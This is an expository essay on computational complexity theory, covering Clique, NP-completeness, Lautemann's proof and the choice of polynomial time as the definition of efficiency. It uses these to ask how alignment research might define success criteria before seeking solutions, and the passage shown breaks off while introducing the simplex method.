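# Defining the problem before solving it: complexity theory as a model for alignment research

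## What a complexity theorist means by a problem, a definition and a proof

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a computation needs. It grew out of computability theory, in which Alan Turing and others, from the 1930s on, worked out what a machine can compute at all. In *Invitation to Complexity Theory*, Goldreich (2012) distinguishes the field from algorithm design, which studies particular methods rather than what any possible method would need to perform a task. Complexity theorists can't begin to study that broader question without an exact statement of the task, so they put a good deal of effort into definitions.

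Some researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, now draw on complexity theory. The Alignment Project, an international fund that started in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute among its backers, has a research agenda on complexity theory. A single example can introduce nearly all of the few terms needed to understand what these researchers hope to borrow.

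### Three hundred mutual friends

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow (2026) imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Complexity theorists call such a group a clique. The employee has the complete record of who is friends with whom and needs only a method for finding the group.

A *computational problem* is a set of possible inputs together with the required answer for each. In the problem Clique, an input is a friendship network and a number k, and the required answer is YES if some k people in the network are all mutual friends and NO otherwise. Facebook's current network with k = 300 is one of infinitely many inputs. That input alone is not hard in the theory's sense, because one of two trivial programs, "print YES" and "print NO", answers it correctly. Clique can be hard only if a single method must give the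 right answer for every network and every k.

The boss wanted names, and the employee can find them using a fast method for the YES/NO question. After a YES, the employee takes one person out of the network and asks again. If the answer is still YES, that person stays out; if it changes to NO, the person goes back in. Once the employee has done this for everybody, the people left are exactly a clique of the size wanted. This is why theorists can work with YES/NO questions, which they call decision problems, without losing much.

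The obvious method for Clique is to try every group of the right size. Even a network of 1,000 people has more than 10^263 groups of 300. Smarter ideas exist, such as growing small cliques into bigger ones, but according to Fortnow nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

*The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) makes "fast" exact by counting the steps an algorithm takes on a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The *worst-case running time* T(n) is the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of length n. The algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if, for some fixed number c, T(n) ≤ n^c + c for every n. *P* is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Theorists read "polynomial time" as "feasible", a convention that has critics and is not literally true. Cook points out that a program needing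 n^100 steps could never finish even at n = 10.

Clique shows why the exact wording of a problem matters. Suppose the boss only ever asks about groups of 300. Trying every group takes roughly n^300 steps, which is hopeless in practice but polynomial by definition, so the problem with 300 fixed is in P. If the group size k varies with the input, the exponent grows with k, so no fixed c bounds the running time of this method. The two versions sound like the same request in conversation, but nobody knows whether the second is in P.

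The worst case is also a harsh standard, because an algorithm fails it by doing badly on a single network, even if it does well on all the others. Richard Karp, one of the founders of the subject, tried an alternative in the mid-1970s, analysing simple rules of thumb on inputs drawn at random. The mathematics worked, but Karp (2010), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalls that the approach "gained limited traction" because nobody could show that the random inputs resembled the ones people meet in practice.

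### Checking, translating, assuming

Suppose someone claims that 300 people on a list form a clique. A computer can check this almost instantly with 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. *NP* is the class of decision problems whose YES answers can be checked efficiently in this way. In Cook's definition, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure such that the answer for an input is YES exactly when some short piece of evidence, called a *certificate*, passes the check. "Short" means no longer than a fixed power of the input's length. For Clique, the certificate is the list of names. The definition requires evidence only for YES answers, and it is hard to see what short piece of evidence could show that Facebook contains no clique of 300 people.

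Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem on its own can ignore the certificate. The famous question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If P = NP, a computer can quickly find an answer to any problem whose answers it can quickly check.

A *reduction* is a method that turns any solution of one problem into a solution of another. The standard kind is a polynomial-time translation f from inputs of problem A to inputs of problem B, such that x is a YES for A exactly when f(x) is a YES for B. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, since we can translate x into f(x), run the algorithm for B on f(x), and report its answer.

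3-SAT, for example, can be translated into a question about friendship networks. In 3-SAT, we are given a logical formula made of clauses, each offering three options, such as "A or B or not-C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. To translate a formula with q clauses, we create one person for each option in each clause, 3q people in all. Two people are friends unless they come from the same clause or contradict each other (one stands for C and the other for not-C). The question is then whether the network contains a clique of size q, meaning q people who are all friends with each other.

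Suppose the network has a group of q people who are all friends. No two of them share a clause, so the group contains exactly one person from each clause. No two of them contradict each other, so all their options can be true together, and the formula is satisfiable. Conversely, if an assignment satisfies the formula, picking one true option from every clause gives q people who are all friends. This completes the proof that Clique is at least as hard as 3-SAT, though logic and friendship have no evident connection.

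A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. It is not obvious that such problems exist. In 1971 Cook proved that satisfiability is one. He expressed the run of an arbitrary checking procedure as a logical formula, with variables for the unknown certificate, so that the formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate would pass. His paper also covers 3-SAT, and since reductions chain together, the friendship translation makes Clique NP-complete too. A fast algorithm for Clique would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Fortnow puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands, including colouring a map with three colours and the YES/NO form of planning a salesman's shortest tour.

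None of this proves that any of these problems is hard. Goldreich distinguishes absolute results, which establish how difficult a task is, from relative results, which connect one task's difficulty to another's. He observes that complexity theory has done much better at relative results. Complexity theorists can show the employee at Meta that the search is as hard as thousands of other problems on which people have failed, but they cannot show that it is hopeless.

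A *hardness assumption* is an unproved statement, used as a premise, that some task has no efficient algorithm. Cryptography depends on such assumptions. The RSA encryption scheme, for instance, is secure only if factoring large whole numbers is hard. Goldreich explains that much of modern cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Proving that they exist would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. But P ≠ NP would not guarantee that one-way functions exist. Cook notes that even if P ≠ NP, every NP problem might have an algorithm that is fast on most inputs, which could make cryptography impossible.

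These premises can turn out to be false. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and said that the newer "post-quantum" standards do not have these weaknesses. A proof that a scheme is secure *if* a certain task is hard remains correct after somebody finds the task easy, but it no longer gives users a reason to trust the scheme.

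### Defining, conjecturing, proving

Three different jobs have been running together so far, and they come apart cleanly.

Lipton (2010), in *definitions definitions do we need them*, describes a definition as a shorthand that a writer could always eliminate. If we replace the word "prime" with its meaning, the statement that there are infinitely many primes still holds, but it is longer and harder to read. Lipton adds that any definition is allowed, even a silly one. A definition therefore cannot be false, but it can fail by being irrelevant, and no proof will reveal that.

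Stating a conjecture is a separate step from defining its terms and from proving it. The conjecture "No polynomial-time algorithm solves Clique" uses only defined terms, and it is true or false even if nobody ever finds out which. It is equivalent to P ≠ NP because Clique is NP-complete. A proof can come decades after the definitions and the conjecture.

By 1972, complexity theorists had defined the P versus NP problem and conjectured an answer, but as of December 2026 there is still no proof. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds introduced polynomial time in the 1960s. Cook introduced NP-completeness in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently arrived at a similar notion. In 1972 Karp supplied the notation and the form of the definition now in use, along with about twenty further complete problems. Karp recalls that once he had Cook's definition, most of the reductions for these problems "were easy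 to find".

A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including ones that make no sense. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow relays one such algorithm. It writes the friendship network as a table of zeros and ones, computes a standard list of numbers from the table (its eigenvalues), and answers YES if two entries at prime-numbered positions in the list differ by more than 1/k. The algorithm doesn't work, but a proof must rule it out, along with infinitely many others that nobody has thought of.

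A reader objected under the post that the need to rule out infinitely many algorithms can't be the real obstacle. Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt also rules out infinitely many algorithms, and it is simple. The objection is fair, but Turing's style of argument, diagonalisation, does not carry over to P and NP. Such arguments generally stay valid if every algorithm can look up the answers to an extra problem, whichever problem is chosen. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that for one choice of extra problem, P and NP become equal. An argument that stays valid when algorithms can look up those answers therefore cannot prove that P and NP are different when they can't.

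Experts disagree sharply about how soon anyone will prove that P ≠ NP. Machines settled several long-standing conjectures in 2026, including an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Fortnow, writing a week later and aware of the same results, still expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Yet both know what a proof would have to establish, as would anyone who read Cook's statement of the problem, which is about ten pages long and is the official one for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize.

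A question's *success criterion* is the stated condition that determines whether a proposed solution is correct. A *posed problem* is a question whose success criterion is precise enough that a stranger can check an answer without asking the person who posed it. P versus NP has been a posed problem for over half a century.

Fortnow separates the formal prize problem, whether P equals NP, from the informal question behind it, whether people can in practice solve what they can check. The two could have different answers. P might equal NP, but through an algorithm too slow to run, or P might differ from NP while ordinary software solves every case anyone cares about.

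### What alignment questions lack

In discussing P = NP, Cook notes that a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would be useful well outside mathematics, helping people design airplane wings, build physical theories or compose music. It would help only to the extent that somebody could supply an efficient procedure for recognising a good result.

Alignment here means getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour, including on work that people cannot check for themselves. Its most important questions concern what a system will do once it is powerful and in use, and researchers seldom agree on a success criterion for them.

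*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts research tasks along a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear tests of success, and experts agree on the verdict, while fuzzy tasks lack such tests. Some fuzzy tasks are harmless. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus without being able to say exactly what makes it one. Others are worse because human judgement about them errs systematically, and the paper places much of alignment in this group. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system real power to see whether it misbehaves, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge what this evidence shows about the system itself, and there is no equivalent of the 44,850 lookups for checking that judgement.

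One response is to treat supplying the missing criterion as the main job. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that technical execution is no longer the main constraint on alignment research, since AI is rapidly taking it over. The scarce skills are turning fuzzy concerns into precise, tractable questions and choosing which directions matter. Africa adds that somebody has to judge whether a formal version captures the right concern. This judgment is needed because, as Lipton points out, any definition is allowed, so a precise one can easily miss the concern.

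The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* conjectures that formalizing some intuitive ideas in AI security would make them far more tractable, as the concept of entropy did for information theory. But the founders of information theory could test their definitions against telephone lines. Complexity theory is a more demanding comparison because, like alignment research, it had to invent its own standards of success, and it has relied on them for fifty years without a proof that settles its central question. What can alignment research learn from it about defining success before looking for solutions?

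## How much of the field rests on short proofs over well-chosen definitions

Karp remembered finding most of his reductions easy once Cook had supplied the definition of NP-completeness. This fits a simple account of complexity theory, in which somebody finds the right definition and the first theorems follow quickly. If that account holds in general, alignment researchers have a strong reason to work on definitions first. A proof is *short*, as the term is used here, if an expert can follow it in a few pages once the definitions are in place. Some of complexity theory's best-loved proofs are short in this sense, but some of its most important ones are much longer. Theorists have also argued publicly about which kind their conferences reward.

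### A short proof in full

Many practical algorithms flip coins. A decision problem is in *BPP* (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) if some polynomial-time algorithm that flips coins answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The probability is over only the coin flips, so an algorithm that always fails on one rare input does not qualify.

The figure 2/3 is arbitrary because we can make errors rarer by running the algorithm repeatedly with fresh coin flips and taking a majority vote. Bun (2023) proves in *Lecture Notes 16* that a number of runs proportional to the input's length n is enough to reduce the chance of error below 2^-n. The running time stays polynomial while the error becomes exponentially small, and the proof below relies on both facts.

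The *polynomial hierarchy* extends NP, where a YES answer needs only a certificate that passes a fast check. At the second level, Σ₂, the answer is YES exactly when there exists a polynomial-length string z such that, for every polynomial-length string y, a fast check of the input, z and y together succeeds. This is like asking whether a player has a move that wins against every possible reply. Higher levels add further rounds of "there exists" and "for every".

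The theorem is that every problem in BPP lies in this second level. This isn't obvious, because BPP is defined by what happens for *most* coin flips, and the definition of the hierarchy has no "most" in it. Clemens Lautemann's proof gets around this with one formula, which Fortnow wrote out in *Lautemann's Beautiful Proof* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he keeps with Bill Gasarch.

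Take a problem in BPP and an algorithm M for it with error at most 2^-n. Suppose M uses m = n^k coin flips for some fixed k, and write them as a string r of m bits. Let A(x, r) be true if M accepts the input x when its coins come up as r. With r fixed, no randomness remains, so computing A takes ordinary polynomial time. Let ⊕ be bitwise parity, which compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Combining every string with a fixed z in this way just rearranges the strings, so if y is uniformly random then z⊕y is too. Lautemann's formula is:

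there exist z₁, …, zₘ such that for every y: A(x, z₁⊕y) or A(x, z₂⊕y) or … or A(x, zₘ⊕y).

In words, there are m shifts such that, for every string y, at least one shifted copy of y makes M accept. The formula has the form needed for the second level, "there exist" followed by "for all". We still need to show that it is true exactly when the correct answer for x is YES.

Suppose the answer is YES, and choose the m shifts at random. For any fixed y, each zᵢ⊕y is a random string, so M wrongly rejects on it with probability at most 2^-n. The shifts are independent, so the probability that M rejects on all m strings is at most (2^-n)^m = 2^(-nm). There are 2^m possible strings y, so the probability that this happens for at least one y is at most 2^m × 2^(-nm) = 2^(m-nm), which is far below 1. Some choice of shifts therefore works for every y, and the formula is true.

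Now suppose the answer is NO. Fix any m shifts zᵢ and choose y at random. Each zᵢ⊕y is a random string, so M wrongly accepts on it with probability at most 2^-n. The probability that M accepts on at least one of them is at most m × 2^-n = n^k/2^n, which is below 1 once n is large enough. So for some y, M rejects on every zᵢ⊕y. Since this holds for every choice of shifts, the formula is false, which completes the proof.

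Bun's lecture notes give the intuition behind the algebra. The set of coin strings that make M accept contains either almost all strings or almost none. A few shifted copies of this set can cover the whole space of strings in the first case but not in the second.

Lautemann's proof is good but imperfect evidence for the tidy account, because it was not the first. Michael Sipser had already placed BPP in the hierarchy using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Péter Gács then used hash functions to show that BPP lies in the second level. All three men worked with the same two definitions, but each still had to find the formula himself.

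Fortnow returned to the proof in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), where he asked why so few theorems about complexity classes had been formalised in Lean, a programming language in which a machine checks a proof against a formal statement. The AI model Claude had little trouble with the two counting arguments, though Lean requires details that people skip. For example, the bound n^k/2^n < 1 fails for some short inputs (lengths two to nine when k = 3), and the proof has to handle these separately, say by storing their answers in a table.

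The hard part was a step so "painfully obviously true" that Fortnow had left it out of the 2025 post. Given x, y and the shifts, a computer can evaluate the whole chain of "or"s in polynomial time. Proving this for a Turing machine in Lean is very complicated, even though the only operations are parity, "or" and running A. Lautemann's proof is short because a trained reader fills in much of it without noticing. Fortnow also tried Cobham's definition of polynomial time, which builds up the fast functions from a few basic ones without mentioning machines, but bitwise parity alone took four helper functions and a recursion along an artificially long counter. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a harder theorem about complexity classes, and he wondered whether readers should ignore the whole post.

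### A complaint from ten theorists

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at two annual conferences, STOC and FOCS, where a program committee picks from several hundred submissions. Ten theorists, including Aaronson, Goldreich and Karp, objected to how the committees were choosing papers. Their *Statement on Conceptual Contributions in Theory* appeared on Aaronson's blog on 7 March 2008.

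The signers complained that committees let technical considerations dominate "conceptual" ones and treated technical simplicity as a drawback, even though a simple observation may change how people think about a problem and open the way to real progress. They used "conceptual" for anything in a paper that its author can explain briefly, with hardly any notation, and that still changes how readers see the subject. A new problem, a new way of modelling a familiar object, or a connection between two known objects could qualify. The signers thought that people call such ideas obvious once they have absorbed them, and suggested asking in reply, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?"

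That definition doesn't mention proof length, and Michael Mitzenmacher pointed out in the comments that a conceptual paper would almost never lack technical content. But the second complaint is directly about short proofs. If the signers were right, a short proof over a new definition was seen as a weakness in 2008.

Most early commenters agreed with them, but the mathematician Gil Kalai replied that weighing novelty against difficulty is the referees' job and that general rules of thumb seldom help. He approved of the high bar for papers claiming a conceptual breakthrough, because the best of these had usually been strong in their formal work too. He also saw no evidence of a real problem, and found it a little strange that people with so much influence on committees were petitioning those committees.

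A commenter who signed as "Kirk" went further, treating the idea that understanding a statement requires proving it as a basic tenet of the field. In Kirk's view, program committees can judge proofs but lack the expertise to judge whether an economist or a physicist will find a new model enlightening. Kirk also described a trick in which someone takes a hard problem that many people have worked on, changes it into one that sounds the same in conversation but avoids the difficulty, and solves the new one easily. An example would be Clique with the group size fixed at 300.

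James Lee argued for using difficulty as a test of definitions. In *STOC Business Meeting, Part I* (2008), he reported that the STOC committee had accepted 80 of 325 papers that year after agreeing to be more open to conceptual work that lacked technical depth. Lee liked simplicity but distrusted it as a motto. He argued that because theorists almost always study idealised models, he often had to judge a new model by how it differed technically from the old one. He thought that if small changes to the old proofs were enough to handle the new model, perhaps nobody had learned anything from it.

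In the comments, Lee made up a paper to show what he meant. A satellite must photograph a list of places, waiting a while at each, and its operators want the quickest tour. If we add half of each place's waiting time to every route that touches it, any tour counts each wait once, so a well-known algorithm for the travelling salesman problem works on this problem too. The definition is new and the problem sounds useful, but the paper is worthless because a two-line proof reduces the problem to a known one.

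Another commenter gave the obvious answer, that a well-motivated new model often has easy first proofs because nobody has tried to prove anything about it before. I think both explanations are right, which makes it harder to recognise a good definition early, because fruitful and empty definitions can both produce short first proofs.

### The conference that was meant to fix it

Some of the signers later founded a conference, Innovations in Computer Science (ICS), and six of the ten sat on its fourteen-member steering committee. My Biased Coin (2009), Mitzenmacher's blog, recorded the announcement at the 2009 STOC business meeting. The conference first met in Beijing on 5–7 January 2010, with room for about thirty papers, and Tsinghua University paid for one author of each to attend. The ICS call for papers asked for research with "a strong conceptual message", and the selection rules said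 that this message would be given significant weight.

In *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?*, Goldreich (2009) argued for it using scores based on his own impressions. Papers he rated 6 or 7 for technical difficulty and 3 or 4 for their conceptual message often got in, while papers he rated 7 for the message and 4 for difficulty rarely did. He thought reviewers find difficulty easier to assess, and to argue about, than importance. Luca Trevisan objected that conferences of this kind would create an imbalance where none existed, penalising hard and unglamorous technical work.

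The results were modest. After the first meeting, Goldreich thought the program looked good and somewhat more conceptual, but he saw no change in the competitive attitudes that had bothered him most. By June 2011 the conference had been renamed Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science. In *Innovating an Innovative Conference on Innovation*, Lipton (2011) judged its first two programs "not all that different" from those of STOC or FOCS.

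In January 2010, Gasarch asked readers of Computational Complexity (2010) for cases in which committees had rejected good conceptual work. He wanted systematic evidence but received a long list of anecdotes. STOC had rejected without comment one commenter's 1988 paper on how processors can coordinate without waiting for each other, and the journal version later won the Dijkstra Prize. Noam Nisan found only one clear mistake in thirty years among the examples, the rejection of the paper that began the study of how much selfish behaviour harms a system's performance. A commenter called Mihai, who knew of about ten of the ICS papers, said the older conferences had rejected them all because they were weak, not because they were innovative.

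According to another commenter in the thread, the paper Cook submitted to STOC in 1971 already had the definitions and their consequences, but the proof that satisfiability is complete appeared only in the final version. If so, the committee accepted the founding paper on NP-completeness before it contained the theorem people now cite it for.

### Goldreich reads four volumes

In *On the status of intellectual values in TOC* (theory of computation), Goldreich (2011) set out to test his feeling that theorists had come to care less about understanding for its own sake. He read the opening parts of the papers in the STOC proceedings of 1983, 1991, 1998 and 2007, usually spending 20 to 30 minutes on each paper. For each, he asked what motive a reader of the time would have taken away. Intellectual motives were curiosity or a wish to understand; instrumental ones were better performance, practical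 use, or overcoming a technical difficulty as an end in itself. Where the motive was intellectual, he also noted whether the text stated it more or less openly.

He covered all 54 papers from 1983, all 58 from 1991 and all 77 from 2007, but only a sample of 20 of the 75 from 1998 because he had grown tired of the exercise. He found an openly stated intellectual motive in 23 papers from 1983 (43%), 22 from 1991 (38%), half of the 1998 sample, and 16 from 2007 (21%). When he also counted unstated motives, the share was almost the same in 1983 (59%) and 2007 (58%), so the decline he found was in how often authors stated their intellectual motives.

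This was a study of stated motives, so it can't show how long the proofs were. A second table in the same essay, which sorts the papers by kind, gives better evidence of that. Goldreich included it because he expected critics to say that young fields have more exploring to do.

| Kind of paper, as Goldreich graded them | 1983 | 1991 | 1998 (sample) | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores new ground | 70% | 36% | 30% | 30% |
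| Follows up earlier work | 15% | 33% | 20% | 27% |
| Between the two | 7% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Addresses an open problem | 7% | 17% | 40% | 32% |

Goldreich graded every paper himself, knowing which year it came from and hoping to confirm a view he already held. In doubtful cases, he tried to grade against that view. He could not define his categories, and compared himself to a classifier that cannot state its own rule. He called this a fundamental drawback, because nobody else can check the figures or extend them to another conference.

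Even so, it would take a lot of misgrading to make a steady share appear to fall from 70% to 36%. The figures are consistent with a field that spent its early years inventing questions and its later years working through them. They don't show whether the 38 exploratory papers of 1983 had short proofs, because an exploratory paper can contain a very long proof and an open problem can be solved in a single page.

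### Proofs that experts gave up on

Other proofs in the field are messy, and Fortnow describes reading one in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). In autumn 1985, as a new graduate student, he was given Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma. The lemma says that if we fix most of the inputs to a certain kind of shallow logical formula at random, the formula almost always becomes much simpler. Theorists use this to prove that shallow circuits must be enormous to do certain jobs. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, but when his adviser Sipser, whose theorem Lautemann had shortened, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, he had none to offer.

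Fortnow did get through that one, but he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, by which any certificate for an NP problem can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits will probably catch a false claim. He also gave up on Ran Raz's parallel repetition theorem, which concerns two players who answer a referee's questions without being able to talk to each other. If they cannot be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning every round when many are played at once falls exponentially towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Multiplying probabilities isn't enough to prove this, because the players can tie their answers in one round to the questions in another, and ruling out any benefit from this is difficult. Fortnow says "Don't even get me started" about László Babai's algorithm, which decides whether two networks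 are the same apart from their labels in only slightly more than polynomial time.

These results are as central as any in the field. An expert who has worked in complexity theory for forty years, and has heard some of the results' authors lecture on them, says he takes parts of them on trust. So good definitions do not always make the important theorems easy.

Several of the hard theorems did get easier to prove, though. Irit Dinur found a much simpler, combinatorial proof of the PCP theorem. Fortnow says he only really understood the switching lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a version based on Kolmogorov complexity, building on a newer proof by Alexander Razborov. Lautemann's theorem has the same history on a smaller scale. The number of short proofs in the field therefore depends on the year in which someone counts them.

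Some papers combine clever definitions or other conceptual contributions with hard proofs, so the two kinds of work can't be neatly separated. Goldreich's favourite example of a paper with important conceptual messages is Håstad's 1996 work on the hardness of Clique, which also contains what Goldreich calls "a hairy Fourier analysis". The PCP theorem required both a definition of a proof that a checker can test by reading a few bits and a very long argument.

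### Forgotten definitions and uncredited ones

The usual examples in favour of defining first are also selected for success. People remember NP-completeness because it was fruitful, and forget the models that a few papers explored and everyone then dropped. Piotr, a commenter on the 2008 statement, called papers with new models high-risk because reviewers can rarely tell whether a model is realistic and interesting enough to last, and most won't be. Rahul Santhanam added that the final word on a conceptual contribution can take decades. A list of famous definitions therefore doesn't show how often new definitions succeed, which could be one time in three or one in three hundred.

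A different bias works in the opposite direction. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that mathematicians give credit for theorems and almost none for the preliminaries that make them easy. In his summary of the profession's unwritten rules, "definitions are worth zero points". He offers his own career as an example. He ranks a result in an old preprint, which he never submitted, as his second best. Once the definitions are right, the result is easy to state and its proof takes a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding a framework in which to express it. He then used one of the preprint's definitions to prove a well-known conjecture, and that proof, rather than the preprint, made his name.

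Bessis is describing only his own work, in a branch of algebra with no special connection to complexity theory. But if he is even roughly right about how credit works, prizes and reputations are a poor guide to where the work was done, and any count based on them would undervalue definitions. His example also shows that it can be hard to say whether a proof is short. The few pages rest on a framework whose details would have filled hundreds more, which Bessis never wrote. A 700-page book by other people later supplied much of what was missing.

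### What share, then?

Goldreich's second table is the closest thing here to a count, but it counts something else. A real count would start with a sample of theorems not chosen for their fame. For each theorem, someone would measure the first published proof, given only the definitions available at the time, and separately record how much work went into those definitions. The count would also need to follow a sample of new definitions, including those that led nowhere. This would be tedious but possible, and two people could compare their results, which Goldreich's method didn't allow.

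Any figure for the share of complexity theory that rests on short proofs would be a guess. The evidence does show that some central results rest on them, most notably Karp's reductions, and that others clearly don't. It also gives a reason to be careful when drawing lessons for alignment. Lee's satellite paper and Karp's reductions both combine a new definition with a short proof, and a reviewer could not have predicted from the proof's length which of the two would matter.

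## Choosing what counts as success: the definition of efficient computation

If a short proof can't show whether the definition it rests on is a good one, people who choose definitions need other tests. Defining efficient computation as polynomial time is a useful case because two of the people who arrived at the definition in the early 1960s, Jack Edmonds and Alan Cobham, published their reasons, and sixty years of use have shown where it fails. Nobody followed a set procedure, but in hindsight the work falls into four steps: collect cases on which everyone agrees, decide what properties the notion must have, propose a class that has them, and then look for cases that the class gets wrong.

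### Fast cases and hopeless ones

Suppose a college knows which pairs of its 60 students are willing to share a double room, and wants to house as many such pairs as possible. This is the maximum matching problem. An obvious algorithm solves it by trying every way of pairing the students, but if everyone is willing to share with everyone, there are about 3 × 10^40 ways to pair all 60.

In *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965), Edmonds gave an algorithm whose number of steps grows no faster than n^4. For 60 students that is about 13 million steps, ignoring constant factors. He worried that mathematicians, who usually ask whether something exists or is finite, would not see the point of improving on an algorithm that already finishes. So he added a digression explaining that by a "good" algorithm he meant one whose difficulty grows "algebraically" with the size of the input (like a fixed power),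 not exponentially. He admitted that the paper's significance rested largely on this distinction having a mathematical meaning, and that he was "not prepared to set up the machinery" to give it one.

An example shows why he cared about growth. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps finishes an input of size 60 in about 0.2 milliseconds, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 36 years. In an hour, the n^3 algorithm can handle inputs of size up to about 15,000, and the 2^n algorithm can handle inputs of size up to 41. A machine a thousand times faster raises those limits to about 150,000 and 51, so faster hardware barely helps the 2^n algorithm.

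Edmonds also had an example of an apparently hopeless problem, deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. The best algorithms he knew for it took exponential time. Babai's algorithm now solves it in almost polynomial time, so the agreed cases were only as reliable as what people knew in 1965.

### What the notion has to satisfy

In a 1964 talk in Jerusalem called "The intrinsic computational difficulty of functions", Cobham asked whether multiplying is harder than adding. Cook (1983), in *An Overview of Computational Complexity*, explains that Cobham stressed the word "intrinsic" because he wanted a theory that did not depend on any particular machine. As a graduate student, Cook tried to prove that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires about n^2 steps, as the school method does, and he was considerably surprised by Andrei Toom's much faster method.

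How fast a machine can multiply depends on what counts as a step. The best method Cook knew of for a standard Turing machine with several tapes took slightly more than linear time, but multiplication takes only linear time on a more flexible machine that Arnold Schönhage had proposed. Cook wrote that either multiplication is easier than people thought or Schönhage's machines cheat. He saw no single right definition of a step.

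If "efficient" meant "linear time", whether multiplication counts as efficient could depend on the machine. Defining it as polynomial time avoids this problem. Cook observed that the competing models can generally simulate one another while at most squaring the running time, so an algorithm that takes n^3 steps on one machine takes at most about n^6 on another, which is still polynomial. Quantum computers may be an exception, since they can factor whole numbers in polynomial time and no known algorithm for ordinary computers does.

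If we feed the output of one efficient program into another, the combination should also count as efficient. Otherwise, reductions would not carry fast algorithms from one problem to the next. Suppose each program takes n^2 steps on an input of length n. The first program's output can be n^2 symbols long, so the second can take n^4 steps, which already breaks a rule such as "at most n^3 steps". Seven such programs in a row can take n^128 steps. Any definition that counts n^2 steps as efficient and allows chaining must therefore allow absurdly large powers of n as well.

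Cobham also characterised the same class without mentioning machines or steps, using a construction that Fortnow describes on Computational Complexity. It treats numbers as strings of binary digits and starts from a few simple functions, which output zero, pick out one of several inputs, or add a 0 or a 1 to the end of a string. Another starting function, called "smash", takes two strings and outputs a 1 followed by as many zeros as the product of their lengths, so two ten-digit strings give a string of 101 digits. We can make new functions by feeding one into another, or by going through an input digit by digit and updating an answer each time with functions we already have. The digit-by-digit method is allowed only if the answer never exceeds the value of some function already in the class.

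Processing the input digit by digit limits the number of rounds to the input's length. Smash lets the output length grow to any fixed power of the input length, and the condition stops that growth from compounding. Without the condition, an update that doubles the length of the answer could turn a 60-digit input into an answer of more than 10^18 digits. Cobham proved that this construction gives exactly the functions that a machine can compute in polynomial time. Two very different descriptions define the same class, which is good evidence that the class doesn't just reflect how Turing designed his machine.

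With efficient computation defined, people could soon state conjectures about it. In his January 1967 course notes, *A Survey of Classes of Primitive Recursive Functions*, Cook compared Cobham's class with a counterpart for nondeterministic machines (the "N" in NP) and conjectured that the counterpart is strictly larger. This was an early form of P ≠ NP, four years before his paper on NP-completeness.

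### Cases on the wrong side of the line

It is easy to invent running times for which the definition gives a silly verdict.

| Steps | Input size | Time at a billion steps a second | Polynomial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | yes |
| 2^n | 60 | 36 years | no |
| n^100 | 2 | 40 trillion years | yes |
| 2^(n/10,000) | 300,000 | 1 second | no |

Cook conceded in 1983 that cases like the last two rows exist in principle, but he argued that it "seems to be an empirical fact" that naturally arising problems do not have best algorithms with such running times. This defence is reasonable and has mostly held up. Unlike the other claims, such as Cobham's theorem, it generalises from the problems people have happened to study, so it could turn out to be false. Edmonds had already called his criterion rough in practice, because nobody needs to solve problems beyond some bounded size.

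Edmonds thought a criterion for good algorithms was worth having because it made their existence a sensible mathematical question, one that could be stated as "concrete conjectures". But he warned that it would be unfortunate if any rigid criterion held back practical algorithms that did not fit it. He pointed to the simplex method, which no one yet knew to be good or not in his sense.

### An algorithm that fails the test and works

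The simplex method solves linear programs, which are problems of finding the best way to use limited resources. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a furniture company that makes *a* armoires, *b* beds and *c* chairs a month, for a profit proportional to 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*. The company can make at most 50 items in total, at most 20 armoires and fewer than 24 chairs. In three dimensions, each limit is a flat boundary, and the possible production plans fill the solid shape inside the boundaries.

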